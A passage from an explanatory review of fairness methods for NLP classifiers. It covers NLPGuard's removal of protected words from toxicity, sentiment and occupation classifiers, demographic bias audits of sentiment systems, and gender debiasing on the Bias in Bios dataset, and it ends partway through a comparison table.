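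Integrated Gradients takes about two hours to process all the flagged comments on one graphics processor, while SHAP takes more than 12 days. Greco and colleagues therefore used Integrated Gradients in all their later experiments.

The deletion test shows that the ranked words matter to the classifier as a set. But a list of the most toxic words is bound to contain many insults and swear words, and removing those would reduce F1 even if the method had ranked the identity terms badly.

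### Tests of the Identifier

To test the labelling, two members of the research team who had read the Equality Act independently labelled the same 400 words. The researchers also recruited crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 246 who correctly rated obvious words such as "friendly" for toxicity. Each word received about five answers. A word counted as protected if more people chose any of the nine categories than chose "none of the above". For comparison, the team used a fixed dictionary of 51 identity terms from earlier research, including work by Dixon and colleagues.

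They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most of the words are not protected. The first expert and GPT-3.5 would have agreed on 67% of the words by chance. The table gives Greco and colleagues' results.

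| Labeller | Protected words among the top 400 | Agreement with expert 1 | Agreement with expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 72 | – | 0.81 |
| Expert 2 | 66 | 0.81 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 93 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Crowdworkers | 108 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Fixed dictionary | 9 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The number of words each pair of labellers shared can be calculated from the counts and kappas. GPT-3.5 found 61 of the first expert's 72 words and added 32 that the expert did not consider protected. The crowdworkers found 53 and added 55. The dictionary's nine words were all on both experts' lists, but it missed the other 63 on the first expert's list. A fixed list would therefore have missed most of the protected words that influenced this classifier, judged by either the experts' labels or GPT-3.5's.

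GPT-3.5 came closer to the experts than the crowdworkers did, and Greco and colleagues conclude that it outperforms them at this task. The comparison was uneven, though, because GPT-3.5 received definitions of the nine categories, while the crowdworkers' question, as published, gives only the category names. Better instructions for the crowdworkers might have narrowed the gap.

### Results on Wikipedia comments

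The researchers made five edited versions of the 159,571 training comments and fine-tuned BERT on each. They ran the Explainer and the Identifier again on the comments that each new classifier flagged. In the table, F1 is for the toxicity label, and AUC is the average over six related labels. The last column counts protected words that were already in the original classifier's top 400.

| Training data | Macro F1 | AUC | Protected words in top 400 | Of these, already in the original list |
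|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.815 | 0.986 | 93 | – |
| Sentences deleted | 0.816 | 0.981 | 37 | 16 |
| Words deleted | 0.828 | 0.981 | 40 | 21 |
| One similar word | 0.812 | 0.983 | 56 | 36 |
| Variants added | 0.783 | 0.981 | 80 | 50 |
| Broader term | 0.812 | 0.983 | 51 | 32 |

Deleting sentences reduced the number of protected words by 60%, and deleting words reduced it by 57%. After sentence deletion, 77 of the original 93 protected words left the top 400, but 21 others entered it. Greco and colleagues report only one round of editing. A developer could repeat the procedure on the remaining words, although each round might bring more protected words into the top 400.

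A word can influence a classifier even after it is removed from the training data, probably because BERT already learned a vector for it in pre-training. The vector for "gay" is similar to those of related words, so whatever the new classifier learns about related words in toxic comments also affects its response to "gay". NLPGuard edits only the training data, so the word still appears in the comments that the classifier has to classify.

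The weak result from adding variants probably has to do with how many there were. Sentence deletion removed about 6,000 comments, or less than 4% of the training data, while the variants added 108,000. That is about 18 copies for each comment with a protected word, presumably because a comment with several such words was copied for each word. The 6,000 comments and their copies made up more than 40% of the resulting training data, and many of the copies contained other identity terms. Greco and colleagues also suggest that the replacement edits did worse than deletion because they introduced new protected words.

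The scores of four example sentences show the effect more directly. The table compares the original classifier with one retrained after deletion.

| Sentence | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| "I like this city! There are many black people!" | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| A sentence in favour of a homosexual marriage bill | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| The sentence about a modern city where gay people are not judged | 0.88 | 0.16 |
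| A sentence that curses a city and adds that many black people live there | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The new classifier lets all three harmless sentences through. The toxic sentence still gets a high score, but now because of the swear words and "hate" rather than "black". It is unclear whether the new classifier would catch a politely worded version of the same complaint, where the reference to black people makes the sentence offensive.

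### Did accuracy improve?

Greco and colleagues say that deletion even improved performance, because the classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments. Macro F1 rose by 0.013 with word deletion, but AUC fell by 0.005. The two can move in opposite directions because only F1 depends on the chosen threshold. A classifier that gives lower scores overall can have a better F1 at a threshold of 0.5 without being better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

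It is also uncertain how much of either change comes from the edits. The researchers took the original classifier ready-made from Detoxify but trained the five new ones themselves, and they report no control classifier trained the same way on unedited data. All five new classifiers have a slightly lower AUC than the original, as one would expect if the training setup accounted for part of the difference. A control would have helped with the word counts too, since any retraining is likely to change which words are in the top 400.

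The researchers trained two more classifiers on the same Wikipedia data after deleting a different set of protected words, which gives a rough check on how much F1 varies. With sentence deletion, macro F1 was 0.816 for one set of words and 0.824 for the other. With word deletion, it was 0.828 and 0.825. Differences of about 0.01 are therefore weak evidence that one edit produces a more accurate classifier than another, but the results do support the claim that deletion did no obvious damage to overall accuracy.

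Even that claim is weak evidence about comments that mention protected groups. These made up less than 4% of the training data, so a classifier could get much worse at judging them without much effect on overall F1. Kennedy and colleagues' classifier missed more hate speech on Gab after they removed the group names, so recall on these comments is worth checking, but Greco and colleagues do not report it.

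### Company reviews

The second set of word deletions came from a test on a different kind of text, reviews of American companies. Greco and colleagues collected 439,163 reviews written by current and former employees between 2008 and 2020. Each review has separate fields for the company's good and bad points. The original toxicity classifier flagged at least one field in 7,224 reviews, or 1.6%. Most of the flagged text was in the field for bad points, but the classifier also flagged what 853 reviewers wrote in the field for good points.

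GPT-3.5 labelled 76 of the 400 most influential words in the flagged texts as protected. The researchers deleted these words, or the comments containing them, from the Wikipedia training data and trained new classifiers. The number of protected words in the top 400 fell to 16 after deleting comments (a 79% drop) and to 19 after deleting only the words (75%). Eight of the 16 words had been in the original list.

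With NLPGuard, a company can adapt a classifier to its own texts without paying anyone to label them for toxicity. The procedure is also fairly quick. For one of the occupation classifiers tested, finding the protected words and editing the data took 35 minutes, and retraining took an hour and a half.

Without labels, however, nobody can tell whether the new classifiers judged the reviews any better. The F1 scores of 0.824 and 0.825 that Greco and colleagues report for this experiment come from Wikipedia comments. The paper also does not say how many reviews the new classifiers flagged. If that number fell sharply, the new ranking would be based on fewer texts, and many words would appear in it on the basis of only one or two occurrences.

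### The same tools choose the words and measure the result

Both experiments used Integrated Gradients and GPT-3.5 first to choose which words to delete and then to count the protected words that were left. A word stays in the training data and is not counted if Integrated Gradients wrongly ranks it as unimportant, or if it is a proxy that GPT-3.5 does not recognise.

The measurement is only partly circular. The Explainer ranks words again for each new classifier, so it can detect protected words that have replaced the deleted ones, and it found 21 of these after sentence deletion. The large overlap with SHAP also suggests that another attribution method would have produced a similar list for the original classifier. But the researchers did not apply SHAP to the new classifiers or ask the experts to label the new lists, either of which would have made the evaluation more independent.

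GPT-3.5's labelling errors make it hard to tell how many protected words remained after deletion. It labelled as protected 32 of the 328 words that the first expert considered unprotected, or about 10%. At that rate, it would label about 39 words as protected in a list of 400 that the expert considered unprotected, which is close to the 37 and 40 that remained after deletion. The actual error rate on the new lists was probably lower, because GPT-3.5 found only 16 protected words in one of the lists from company reviews. Still, some of the remaining words may not be protected, and some of the improvement may come from deleting unprotected words.

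Replacing protected words with broader terms can also hide reliance on protected attributes from the count. If the Moderator replaces the names of many groups with "person", the new classifier may learn to treat "person" as a sign of toxicity, much as happened with the placeholder in Garg and colleagues' experiment with blindness. The count would not include "person" because it is not a protected word.

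### A count of words is not a measure of effect

The count gives every word in the top 400 the same weight, however many comments it affects. Suppose "gay" adds 0.4 to the scores of 1,000 comments, and 20 rare words for nationalities each add 0.4 to the score of a single comment. Correcting only the rare words reduces the count from 21 to 1 but fixes the scores of just 20 comments, whereas correcting only "gay" reduces the count to 20 and fixes the scores of 1,000.

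Because the count stops at rank 400, a word that drops from rank 390 to rank 410 leaves it even if its attribution has barely changed, and the drop may only mean that other words have risen. The count also covers only words that push flagged comments towards "toxic". It would miss cases where a classifier overlooks abuse of Christians because it has learned to associate "Christian" with harmless text, which Ravuru and Srivastava's results suggest can happen.

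For these reasons, a 60% drop in the count does not mean that the classifier's scores depend 60% less on protected attributes. An identity swap would measure that dependence more directly, but Greco and colleagues report no swaps. For example, the sentence about the modern city still scores 0.16 after retraining, but they do not give its score with "straight" in place of "gay". They also do not compare false positive rates between groups, so it is unclear whose harmless comments the new classifiers stopped flagging.

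Greco and colleagues propose using the Explainer and Identifier to compare existing classifiers by their reliance on protected words. This works only if attributions can accurately rank models by bias, which Wang and colleagues later tested for hate speech detection. Greco and colleagues also applied NLPGuard to occupation classifiers, where it removed most of the influential gender words. In a sentiment classifier, deleting words left the number of protected words unchanged.

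### Black desks and slurs

The Identifier labels words without using the sentences they come from. Greco and colleagues give the example of "black", which NLPGuard deletes both from a complaint about who gets hired fast, where it refers to race, and from "I bought a new black desk", where it does not.

Deleting "black" from one sentence about furniture does little harm. The larger problem is that deletion removes all the harmless uses of "black" and "gay", which could have taught the classifier that these words are usually not toxic. Dixon and colleagues instead added harmless examples. Deletion can also leave a label that no longer fits. If "Gay people disgust me" is labelled toxic, deletion turns it into "People disgust me" but keeps the label.

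Slurs present a similar difficulty. A racial slur refers to race, and the GPT-3.5 prompt makes no exception for words that are abusive in themselves, so some of the 93 words may have been slurs. Slurs are often good evidence that a comment is toxic. Badjatiya and colleagues had warned against removing obviously hateful words and suggested using a dictionary of abusive words to keep them from being removed. NLPGuard has no such step, although a developer could add one between the Identifier and the Moderator.

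Greco and colleagues tried labelling words in context. They gave the language model up to ten sentences containing each word, and 75% of the labels matched those for the word alone. Some of the others were contradictory, especially when the sentences were long. Greco and colleagues plan a version of NLPGuard that edits a sentence only if the word refers to a protected attribute there. That version would leave a sentence about a black desk unchanged, but it would still edit harmless sentences about black people, which are the most important ones for the classifier to train on.

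### Other limitations the researchers acknowledge

The NLPGuard paper acknowledges that errors in the attributions carry over into the later steps, and notes that developers can replace Integrated Gradients with a better method when one becomes available. A better method would improve the choice of words, but the evaluation would still not be independent if the same method also produced the final count.

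Labelling is partly subjective, and both language models and crowdworkers can introduce biases. A language model may associate words with groups because of stereotypes in its training data. The crowdworkers were mostly educated Americans, and 52% were white and 7% African. The Equality Act's categories also leave out characteristics such as social class, physical appearance and genetic heritage, but adding a category for the language model only requires changing the prompt.

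Developers can also exclude a category from the edits when the task depends on it. This is how Greco and colleagues apply their condition that classifiers should avoid protected words "unless necessary". But the choice applies to a whole category, and in toxicity detection the same identity term can be essential in one comment and irrelevant in another.

Sentence deletion is a poor choice for small datasets or very common words. Most biographies, for instance, contain "he" or "she", so deleting every text with either word would leave little to train on. Greco and colleagues recommend word deletion in these cases.

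Sending text to crowdworkers or an outside language model can expose sensitive information. The risk is small when the Identifier sends only single words, but it would grow with the planned version, which needs whole sentences to determine what a word means.

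## Gender, race and religion cues in sentiment classifiers

Identity terms are less relevant to sentiment classifiers than to toxicity classifiers, which sometimes need them to detect insults. "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" express the same emotion, so a classifier that scores them differently is relying on gender.

### An audit of 219 competition entries

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, used such pairs to test the entries to a competition. Fifty teams had built systems that rate the anger, fear, joy or sadness of a tweet's author from 0 to 1, or the author's valence (how positive the author feels). Along with the usual test tweets, the teams had to run their systems on 8,640 sentences without knowing where they came from. They learned what the sentences were for only after the competition,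 so they could not prepare.

The sentences came from eleven templates. Seven include an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, as in "I saw my dad in the market". Each sentence refers to a person by either a noun phrase from one of ten matched pairs or one of 40 first names. Half the names are typical of African Americans, such as "Latisha" and "Darnell", and half of European Americans. For each entry, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race. Each race pair consists of the average score for a sentence with the 20 African American names and the average for the same sentence with the 20 European American names.

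The table shows how many entries gave one group consistently higher scores, using a significance test corrected for the large number of comparisons.

| Task | Entries | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
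| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

76% of entries had a consistent gender difference and 85% had a consistent race difference. The direction of the gender difference varied with the emotion. For race, most entries associated African American names with anger, fear and sadness, and European American names with joy and positive feelings.

The differences were mostly small. Among entries with a consistent gender difference, the average was at most 0.03, although changing a single gendered word moved one entry's score by 0.34. Race differences averaged about 0.01 in whichever direction each group of entries favoured. They probably look smaller partly because averaging over 20 names hides differences between individual names. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether differences of this size matter in practice. They could matter when a company uses the scores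 to rank people, for example if a support system answers an angry man before an equally angry woman.

Entries without a consistent difference between genders could still be sensitive to gender. In the four emotion tasks, their scores changed by about 0.04 on average when the gender changed, roughly twice as much as those of entries with a consistent difference, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of these entries also did poorly on the ordinary tweets.

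The organisers' baseline learned only from the individual words in the training tweets. Its race differences were tiny and ran opposite to the more common pattern, with slightly higher valence for African American names. Most teams also used outside resources, such as pre-trained models and dictionaries of emotional words. These resources are a likely source of the more common pattern, but the audit did not test them separately.

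### Changing only a person's name

Template sentences are simpler than most real text. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, instead took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources, replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, and recorded how the scores changed. Their sentiment model gave these scores on a scale from −1 to +1:

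| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| I hate Katy Perry. | −0.10 |
| I hate Justin Timberlake. | −0.30 |
| I hate Taylor Swift. | −0.40 |
| I hate Rihanna. | −0.60 |

The difference between a comment's highest and lowest scores across all the names averaged 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the source, or about a fifth of the scale. For a toxicity model with scores from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.10 to 0.12, or about a tenth of the scale. A longer list of names tends to produce a larger difference, so these figures measure the extremes rather than the effect of a typical name swap.

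The test measures more than reliance on protected attributes, because a model may have learned that people write angrily about a particular politician, whatever that politician's race or sex. Sometimes the name should change the score, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge, such as when a sentence compares someone to Hitler or to Gandhi. They suggest scoring a sentence with many different names and using the average, which needs no retraining. This removes the effect of the original name but requires running the model once for each substitute.

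*Automated Ableism* (2023) applied the same kind of measurement to disability. Adding disability terms to a sentence lowered its sentiment score by 0.25 with VADER and 0.21 with TextBlob, two widely used tools that look words up in a sentiment dictionary.

### Tests of newer models

Researchers still use Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentences. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) ran them on four small language models, and all four rated emotions as slightly more intense when the person was female. The results for race were mixed. One model gave consistently higher scores for European American names, and another gave slightly higher scores for African American names. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the collection as a "bias stress test rather than a demographic mirror", because its balanced templates do not reflect how people write about each group. *BTC-SAM* (2025)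 uses a language model to write more varied test sentences and then swap the identity terms.

A larger test covers religion as well as gender. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, fine-tuned two versions of BERT on each of 19 Bengali sentiment datasets. The two were mBERT, pre-trained on 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, pre-trained on Bengali. They tested the resulting 38 classifiers on sentences that differed in the identity they expressed, either directly or through names and vocabulary.

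| Attribute | Classifiers favouring one group | Classifiers favouring the other |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male, 61% | Female, 24% |
| Religion | Muslim, 61% | Hindu, 24% |
| Nationality | Bangladeshi, 50% | Indian, 26% |

With more than 11,000 directly worded pairs for each attribute, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. The percentages therefore show how common consistent differences were, not how large they were. When Das and colleagues compared the predicted labels instead of the scores, they found a significant relationship with identity in only 24% to 32% of the classifiers.

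In one extreme case, a classifier scored "Water is an important element of the environment" at 0.98 out of 1 when the sentence used *pani*, the word for water common in Bangladesh, but at 0.11 when it used *jol*, the word common in India. Neither word names a group, so a list of identity terms would probably omit both.

The direction of the bias depended on the model as well as the training data. With two of the datasets, mBERT classifiers favoured female identities and BanglaBERT classifiers favoured male ones. Testing a dataset with one model therefore cannot establish that it is safe. BanglaBERT classifiers showed consistent differences in 42 of 57 comparisons, and mBERT classifiers in 51. The team found no significant link between the direction of the bias and the dataset developers' gender, religion or nationality, but developers of only 12 datasets answered the team's survey.

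Names also affect the output of prompted language models. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from the news and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the politician. The answers varied with the name for every model in all six languages tested. Models generally gave more negative answers for far-right politicians and more positive answers for those on the left and in the centre. Larger models were more accurate but had stronger biases.

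This experiment concerns political alignment, not race, sex or religion. Its correction is still relevant because Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with a fictional person of the same gender, birth year and country. The models' answers became more consistent, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases, so much of the variation came from what the models had learned about particular politicians. The fictional names still signal gender and origin, so the replacement would not remove reliance on those attributes.

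These 2025 tests all used models well behind the leading ones of late 2026. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found that six models still consistently preferred some first names to others when filling a blank, though it did not measure sentiment. Gender had the largest influence, followed by age, the name's popularity and race.

### NLPGuard on posts about India's 2019 election

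These studies measured reliance on identity, but most did not try to remove it through training. Greco and colleagues tried to do so in a sentiment classifier using NLPGuard, their procedure for finding influential protected words and editing the training data. They fine-tuned BERT on about 160,000 tweets and Reddit comments about India's 2019 general election, each labelled negative, neutral or positive, and kept another 40,000 for testing.

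They ranked words separately for the texts the classifier rated negative and positive, and had GPT-3.5 label the top 200 in each list. It marked 16 words in the negative list and 11 in the positive list as protected. (The paper's results table gives the positive figure as 11 out of 400, but the text gives 200, and only 200 fits the 6% in the table.) The researchers then deleted either the protected words or whole posts containing them, and trained new classifiers.

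| Training data | Protected words, negative list | Of these, in the original list | Protected words, positive list | Of these, in the original list | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | – | 11 | – | 0.96 |
| Posts deleted | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Words deleted | 16 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 0.96 |

Deleting posts roughly halved both counts. Deleting words removed nearly all the original protected words from the lists, but 14 new ones entered the negative list and nine the positive list, so the totals did not change.

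More new protected words appeared than one-for-one replacement would explain. If 14 words leave a list in which 8% of words are protected, and their replacements are protected at the same rate, only about one new protected word should appear. This may be because related words occur together. Suppose a negative post contains both "Muslim" and "mosque", and NLPGuard deletes only "Muslim". The post is still labelled negative, so the classifier can learn to use "mosque" instead. Deleting the whole post would remove both words.

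Another possibility is that retraining changes the list even when the data stays the same. Greco and colleagues trained no control classifier that could settle this, either here or in the toxicity experiment. Labelling errors may matter too. In the toxicity experiment, GPT-3.5 wrongly marked 10% of unprotected words as protected. Its error rate for the words here is unknown, but at 10% it would mark about 20 words as protected in a list of 200 that contained none, which is more than it marked in either list here.

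The unchanged F1 shows that neither edit noticeably reduced overall accuracy. What else the score shows depends on where the labels came from. Kapur and Harikrishnan (2022), in *Comparative Study of Sentiment Analysis for Multi-Sourced Social Media Platforms*, used what appears to be the same collection of 200,118 posts and do not say whether people or a program labelled them. If a program did, an F1 of 0.96 shows mainly that BERT can reproduce the program's labels, not that it can recognize opinions about the election.

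### Deleting a word from one class only

In this experiment, Greco and colleagues deleted a protected word only from training posts in the class it had helped to predict. They removed words on the negative list from negative posts and words on the positive list from positive posts. They left neutral posts unchanged because, in their view, these contain no specific patterns for the classifier to learn.

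As with toxic comments, editing only one class could reverse a word's effect. Suppose each class has 1,000 training posts, and the name of a religious group occurs in 60 negative, 40 neutral and 20 positive ones. The name is on the negative list, so NLPGuard deletes it from the 60 negative posts. The table compares the name's frequency in each class with its frequency in the other two combined. A ratio above 1 makes the name evidence for the class, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence against it.

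| Class | Posts with the name, before | Ratio before | Posts with the name, after | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 60 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 40 | 1.0 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Positive | 20 | 0.4 | 20 | 1.0 |

Before the edit, the name doubles the odds that a post is negative. Afterwards it never occurs in a negative post, so a classifier that counts words would treat it as strong evidence that a post is neutral rather than negative. Deleting the 60 posts instead of the word would have almost the same effect. The classifier might then rate a hostile post about the group as neutral because the post names the group.

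This is an inference from the study's design, and the study did not test it. The effect on BERT would probably be weaker than in the example, because BERT also uses context and what it learned in pre-training. But NLPGuard's count would not reveal the problem, because the name would drop off the negative list, which would look like success, and the researchers did not rank words for neutral texts.

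Deleting the name from all three classes would avoid the imbalance. Keeping it in 20 posts of each class would too, and would leave the classifier some examples to learn from. To check the existing classifiers, a researcher could take negative posts that mention a group whose name NLPGuard deleted, replace that name with a group name NLPGuard kept, and see whether the posts score as more negative.

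## Deleting gender words from biographies in occupation classifiers

An occupation classifier assesses a person using a text about them, so a mistake caused by the word "she" can keep that person from seeing a job advertisement or getting an interview. Most research on the problem uses Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues assembled from the web.

The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 397,340 biographies in the 28 most common occupations, drawn from archive files covering 2014 to 2018. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. Half of the biographies have 72 words or fewer. Because people usually write such texts in the third person, the researchers could infer each subject's gender from the pronouns, though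 this method leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

They trained three kinds of classifier: a logistic regression on the set of words in a biography (a "bag of words"), a logistic regression on the average of published vectors for those words, and a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order. They trained and tested each kind on the full biographies, and again after deleting the subject's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

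### What changed when the gender words were swapped or deleted

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much the classifiers relied on gender words by swapping these words for their opposite-gender counterparts in the test biographies and removing first names. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with the averaged vectors and 4.6% with the neural network. Removing the first names may account for some of these changes.

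The errors often followed stereotypes. The bag-of-words classifier recognised some female rappers only when their biographies used male words. With the original female words, it labelled 14.7% of these women as models. It also labelled some male paralegals as attorneys until the researchers switched the pronouns in their biographies to female ones.

The gap between the classifiers' true positive rates for women and men correlated strongly with the share of women in each occupation, with coefficients of 0.82 to 0.86. The larger that share, the better the classifiers recognised the occupation's women relative to its men.

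Deleting the gender words left accuracy roughly the same and narrowed the gaps, but the correlations fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect with a simple one-layer classifier. It combined the gaps of all 28 occupations into a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. Deleting names and pronouns reduced this figure from 0.173 to 0.111 and the largest gap for any occupation from 0.511 to 0.385. The average true positive rate across occupations fell only from 0.788 to 0.785.

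Deleting gender words removed about a third of the combined gap with almost no loss in performance. That is a good result for such a simple edit, but a gap of 0.385 in one occupation is still very large.

### How the gaps compound an imbalance

If the smaller group in an occupation also has the lower true positive rate, it will make up an even smaller share of the people a recruiter finds using the classifier. In the test set, 14.6% of surgeons are women. With gender words available, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would make up 11.6% of the surgeons it found.

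In general, if π is the share of women before the classifier selects people and π′ is their share among those it correctly recognises, then

π′ / (1 − π′) = π / (1 − π) × TPR_women / TPR_men

For surgeons, the last ratio is 0.77, so each round of selection cuts by 23% the odds that a surgeon in the pool is a woman. If the rates stayed the same, a second round would reduce women's share to 9.2% and a third to 7.2%.

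De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds using the neural network's gaps. They widened the gap as the smaller group's share fell, following the pattern across occupations, so the imbalance kept growing. The simulation assumes that the only candidates in each round are the people recognised in the previous one. Real labour markets have new entrants and recruiters who use other methods, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but does not forecast how fast an occupation would change.

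### Proxies for the deleted words

De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting gender words to the curtain that orchestras often use to hide musicians during auditions. The sound of a musician's shoes can still reveal their sex, so many orchestras also put down a carpet. Similarly, the researchers' classifiers could still guess a subject's gender about two-thirds of the time after the deletion.

To find the words responsible, they used the recurrent network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. A network trained to predict gender gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Of the networks trained to predict occupation, the one trained without pronouns gave "women" more weight in every occupation than the one trained with them. They interpret this as a sign that the network trained without pronouns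 used the word as a proxy.

This evidence is suggestive, but attention weights do not measure how much the prediction would change without the word. Since the weights add up to 1, deleting pronouns shifts their weight to the remaining words, whatever those words mean. A comparison with neutral words would have made the case stronger. The word "women" can also be relevant to the job, as in the biography of a doctor who specialises in women's health.

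A related test shows why deleting words only from the training data is risky. When the researchers tested the network trained without pronouns on biographies that still contained "she", it gave the word more attention than the network trained with pronouns did. The pronoun-free training had not removed what the network got from published word vectors, which already encode the similarity of "she" to "woman" and "mother".

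Proxies are common in résumés too. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) removed names, gender words and hobbies from résumés. A model based on word frequencies could still distinguish women's résumés from men's with an AUC of 0.75, and BigBird, a language model for long texts, reached 0.82. Removing more words hid more of the gender information, but hiding all of it made the screening significantly worse.

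### Swap tests and group gaps can disagree

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, repeated the deletion with a stronger model and a much longer list of gender words and names. They fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on biographies from the seven occupations with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. They either deleted the gender words from the training biographies or added copies with the words swapped. The last column of the table shows the average change in predicted probability when they swapped the gender words in a test biography.

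| Training data | True positive rate gap | Change after a gender swap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Gender words deleted | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.122 | 0.008 |

Adding swapped copies almost eliminated the classifier's reliance on the listed words but left about 90% of the gap. Even that reduction is uncertain, because the gap varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs. Most of the gap must therefore have come from other differences between men's and women's biographies, which could be proxies or real differences in the work they do. For example, the biographies of a sports medicine physician and a family medicine physician have the same label but describe different jobs.

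Deleting gender words left about two-thirds of the swap effect, which fits the earlier finding about "she". The test biographies still contained gender words, and BERT had learned about those words in pre-training.

### Using names instead of gender labels

Romanov and colleagues wanted to reduce the gaps without labels for anyone's gender or race, which employers often lack or may not be allowed to use. Instead, they used published vectors of people's names. Names given to similar people tend to have similar vectors. When the researchers grouped the names by similarity, one group contained mostly Asian names and another mostly women's names.

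Their method adds a penalty to the training loss when the classifier's confidence in the right occupation varies with the name. In one version, the penalty compares the average confidence for different groups of names. In the other, the loss is

L = L′ + λ × average over occupations of ‖E[(pᵢ − p̄)(nᵢ − n̄)]‖

Here L′ is the ordinary loss, pᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to person *i*'s true occupation, nᵢ is the vector of that person's name, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Overbars and E both denote averages within the occupation. The double bars denote the length of the covariance inside them.

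Suppose a name's vector is a single number, +1 for typical women's names and −1 for typical men's names, and an occupation has equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives the women a probability of 0.5 and the men 0.7, the covariance is −0.1 and the penalty is 0.1λ. If both groups get 0.6, the penalty is zero. The classifier doesn't take names as input, so an employer can use it without collecting them.

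The method had little effect on the biographies. The best version reduced the combined gender gap from 0.173 to 0.165 and the race gap from 0.051 to 0.047. Deleting names and pronouns alone reduced the gender gap to 0.111, and adding the penalty reduced it only slightly further, to 0.107.

The penalty worked much better on a census dataset for predicting income, where it cut the gender gap from 0.299 to 0.163. That task was easier because the data has columns for sex and race, and the researchers generated artificial names from those columns. The biography classifier had a separate weight for each of more than 11,000 words and overfitted. With a strong penalty, the gender gap on the training biographies fell to 0.05, but on new biographies it stayed above 0.1.

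### Null-space projection

A different approach is to keep the gender words in the text and remove gender from the vector that represents it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights *w* define a direction along which men's and women's biographies differ.
2. Remove the part of every vector *x* that lies in this direction, replacing *x* with x − (w·x / w·w) w.
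3. Train a new gender classifier on the changed vectors and remove its direction as well.
4. Stop when no linear classifier can predict gender better than guessing.

For example, if x = (3, 4) and w = (1, 1), then w·x = 7 and w·w = 2, so the new vector is (3 − 3.5, 4 − 3.5), or (−0.5, 0.5). The old gender classifier gives this and every other projected vector a score of zero. The process has to be repeated because many directions carry some information about gender. For BERT's vectors of 768 numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 gender classifiers.

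They also trained each gender classifier on people from a single randomly chosen occupation, because gender may be unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable within one occupation, such as nursing.

The occupation classifier's last layer is linear, so it cannot use gender information that linear classifiers cannot detect, but a non-linear model might. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before projection and 49.3% after. A small neural network still achieved 85.0% after projection.

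On the biographies, projection with BERT roughly halved the combined gap, from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With averaged word vectors, the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation fell to 0.43, compared with 0.71 when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the gender words. Projection can do more than deletion here because it learns from the subjects' gender labels instead of a word list, so it also removes proxies. For the same reason, it can remove information relevant to the job.

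### NLPGuard compared with two other methods

Greco and colleagues compared word deletion in NLPGuard with null-space projection and with the attention penalty of Attanasio and colleagues. This penalty discourages low entropy in BERT's attention weights so that the model uses more context for every word. For example, if a word's attention weights over four words are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, their entropy is 0.17, compared with 1.39 if all four weights are 0.25.

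Greco and colleagues removed first names from the biographies and fine-tuned five binary BERT classifiers, each to detect one common occupation, such as nurse. They then counted the gender words among each classifier's 400 most influential words, as they did for toxicity. They left out the professor classifier because its list had no gender words. The table gives the number of gender words for the other four, with macro F1 in brackets.

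| Occupation | Original | Word deletion | Null-space projection | Attention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
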